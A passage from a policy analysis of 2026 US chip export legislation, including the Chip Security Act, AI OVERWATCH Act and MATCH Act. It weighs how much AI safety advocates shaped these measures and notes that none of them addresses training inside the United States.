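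Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms themselves before January, when Democrats would take control of both chambers after winning them in November. Trump wanted the money in the defence bill, including funds for the war with Iran. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president would have to sign almost anything attached to it. Trump had also repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so he would give up little that he openly wanted by accepting the main prohibition.

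The influence of safety groups is harder to establish. No report traces a vote or a change in the text to them, and the lawmakers quoted in the coverage talk about war, smuggling and American leadership. The technical advice also came from several sources. Mast said he had relied partly on help from the Trump administration, and FDD Action took its estimates of Chinese computing power from McGuire.

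Safety advocates have the strongest claim to credit for the Chip Security Act. Researchers concerned about frontier AI had explained in 2024 how location verification could work, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had argued for it in Congress. The smuggling scandal then gave lawmakers a problem that location verification was well suited to address. Advocates who had talked only about uncontrolled AI in those years would have had much less to offer lawmakers in November.

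### Training inside the United States

None of the requirements described above would apply to an American company training a model in Virginia. Those who support the requirements for safety reasons can hope at most for some capacity that a later government could use domestically.

| Measure | Effect on dangerous training at home | Capacity it leaves | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
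| AI OVERWATCH Act | None; it aims to keep more chips available to American buyers | A definition of powerful chips in statute; reports to Congress on proposed sales to China | Any record of who holds chips in the United States |
| Chip Security Act | None; it covers chips sent abroad | Tools for checking where chips are, or who has them | A duty to use them at home; knowledge of what the chips are doing |
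| MATCH Act | None | Chipmaking that stays concentrated in allied countries, where later rules could reach it | Any form of tracking |
| November rule on remote access | None apparent, since it works through exports and transfers abroad | Checks on data-centre customers; a limit based on total computing power | Checks on what the customers train |

The Chip Security Act would leave behind the hardware most useful for tracking chips inside the United States. If Nvidia builds tracking into its products for foreign customers, it could probably offer the same software to American customers at little extra cost. If the government then wanted to create the register of chips that Luke Muehlhauser proposed in 2023, it would need legal authority and a reason to use it, but it would not have to wait years for new equipment.

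The November rule may be the more important precedent. Most chip controls are based on where a chip is going, but this one is based on how much computing power a customer uses and calls for a check on who the customer is. A licence for large training runs would need the same two kinds of information. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* proposed in April to govern AI in layers, with thresholds for training, limits on the use of finished models and checks on who accesses them through the cloud. The rule provides part of the last layer, but only for foreign companies. Safety groups have no documented role in it.

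Some provisions could also make domestic limits harder to enact. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require officials to certify that the United States is keeping its lead in installed processing power. That test applies only to export licences, but more American computing power counts as success under it. An advocate who later asked Congress to cap the size of American training runs would be asking it to give up an advantage it had just promised to protect.

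### How much advocates gained

The defence bill would create a legal barrier to Blackwell sales lasting at least into 2028, end the existing H200 licences, introduce tracking for exported chips and tighten limits on chipmaking machines. Before Scott gave his approval, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of these measures passing at up to 65 per cent. The chance was probably much higher afterwards.

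These measures would add less to existing policy than they appear to. Trump already opposed selling Blackwells to China, no licensed H200s had arrived by May, and a president could still approve new H200 sales unless Congress overrode his veto. The ban is most useful as protection against another reversal like those of 2025. The MATCH Act could matter for longer, because a chip factory that cannot get machines in 2027 will produce fewer chips for years.

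Safety advocates can reasonably claim credit for the tracking requirement and some credit for the other measures. They have gained some delay for Chinese developers, which is valuable if having fewer frontier laboratories makes a catastrophe less likely. None of these measures helps the American government find out what American laboratories are training.

Proposals of that kind were moving separately and more slowly. The House defence bill included a programme to report and analyse AI failures, but only within the Defense Department. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which promised to curb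 the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership.
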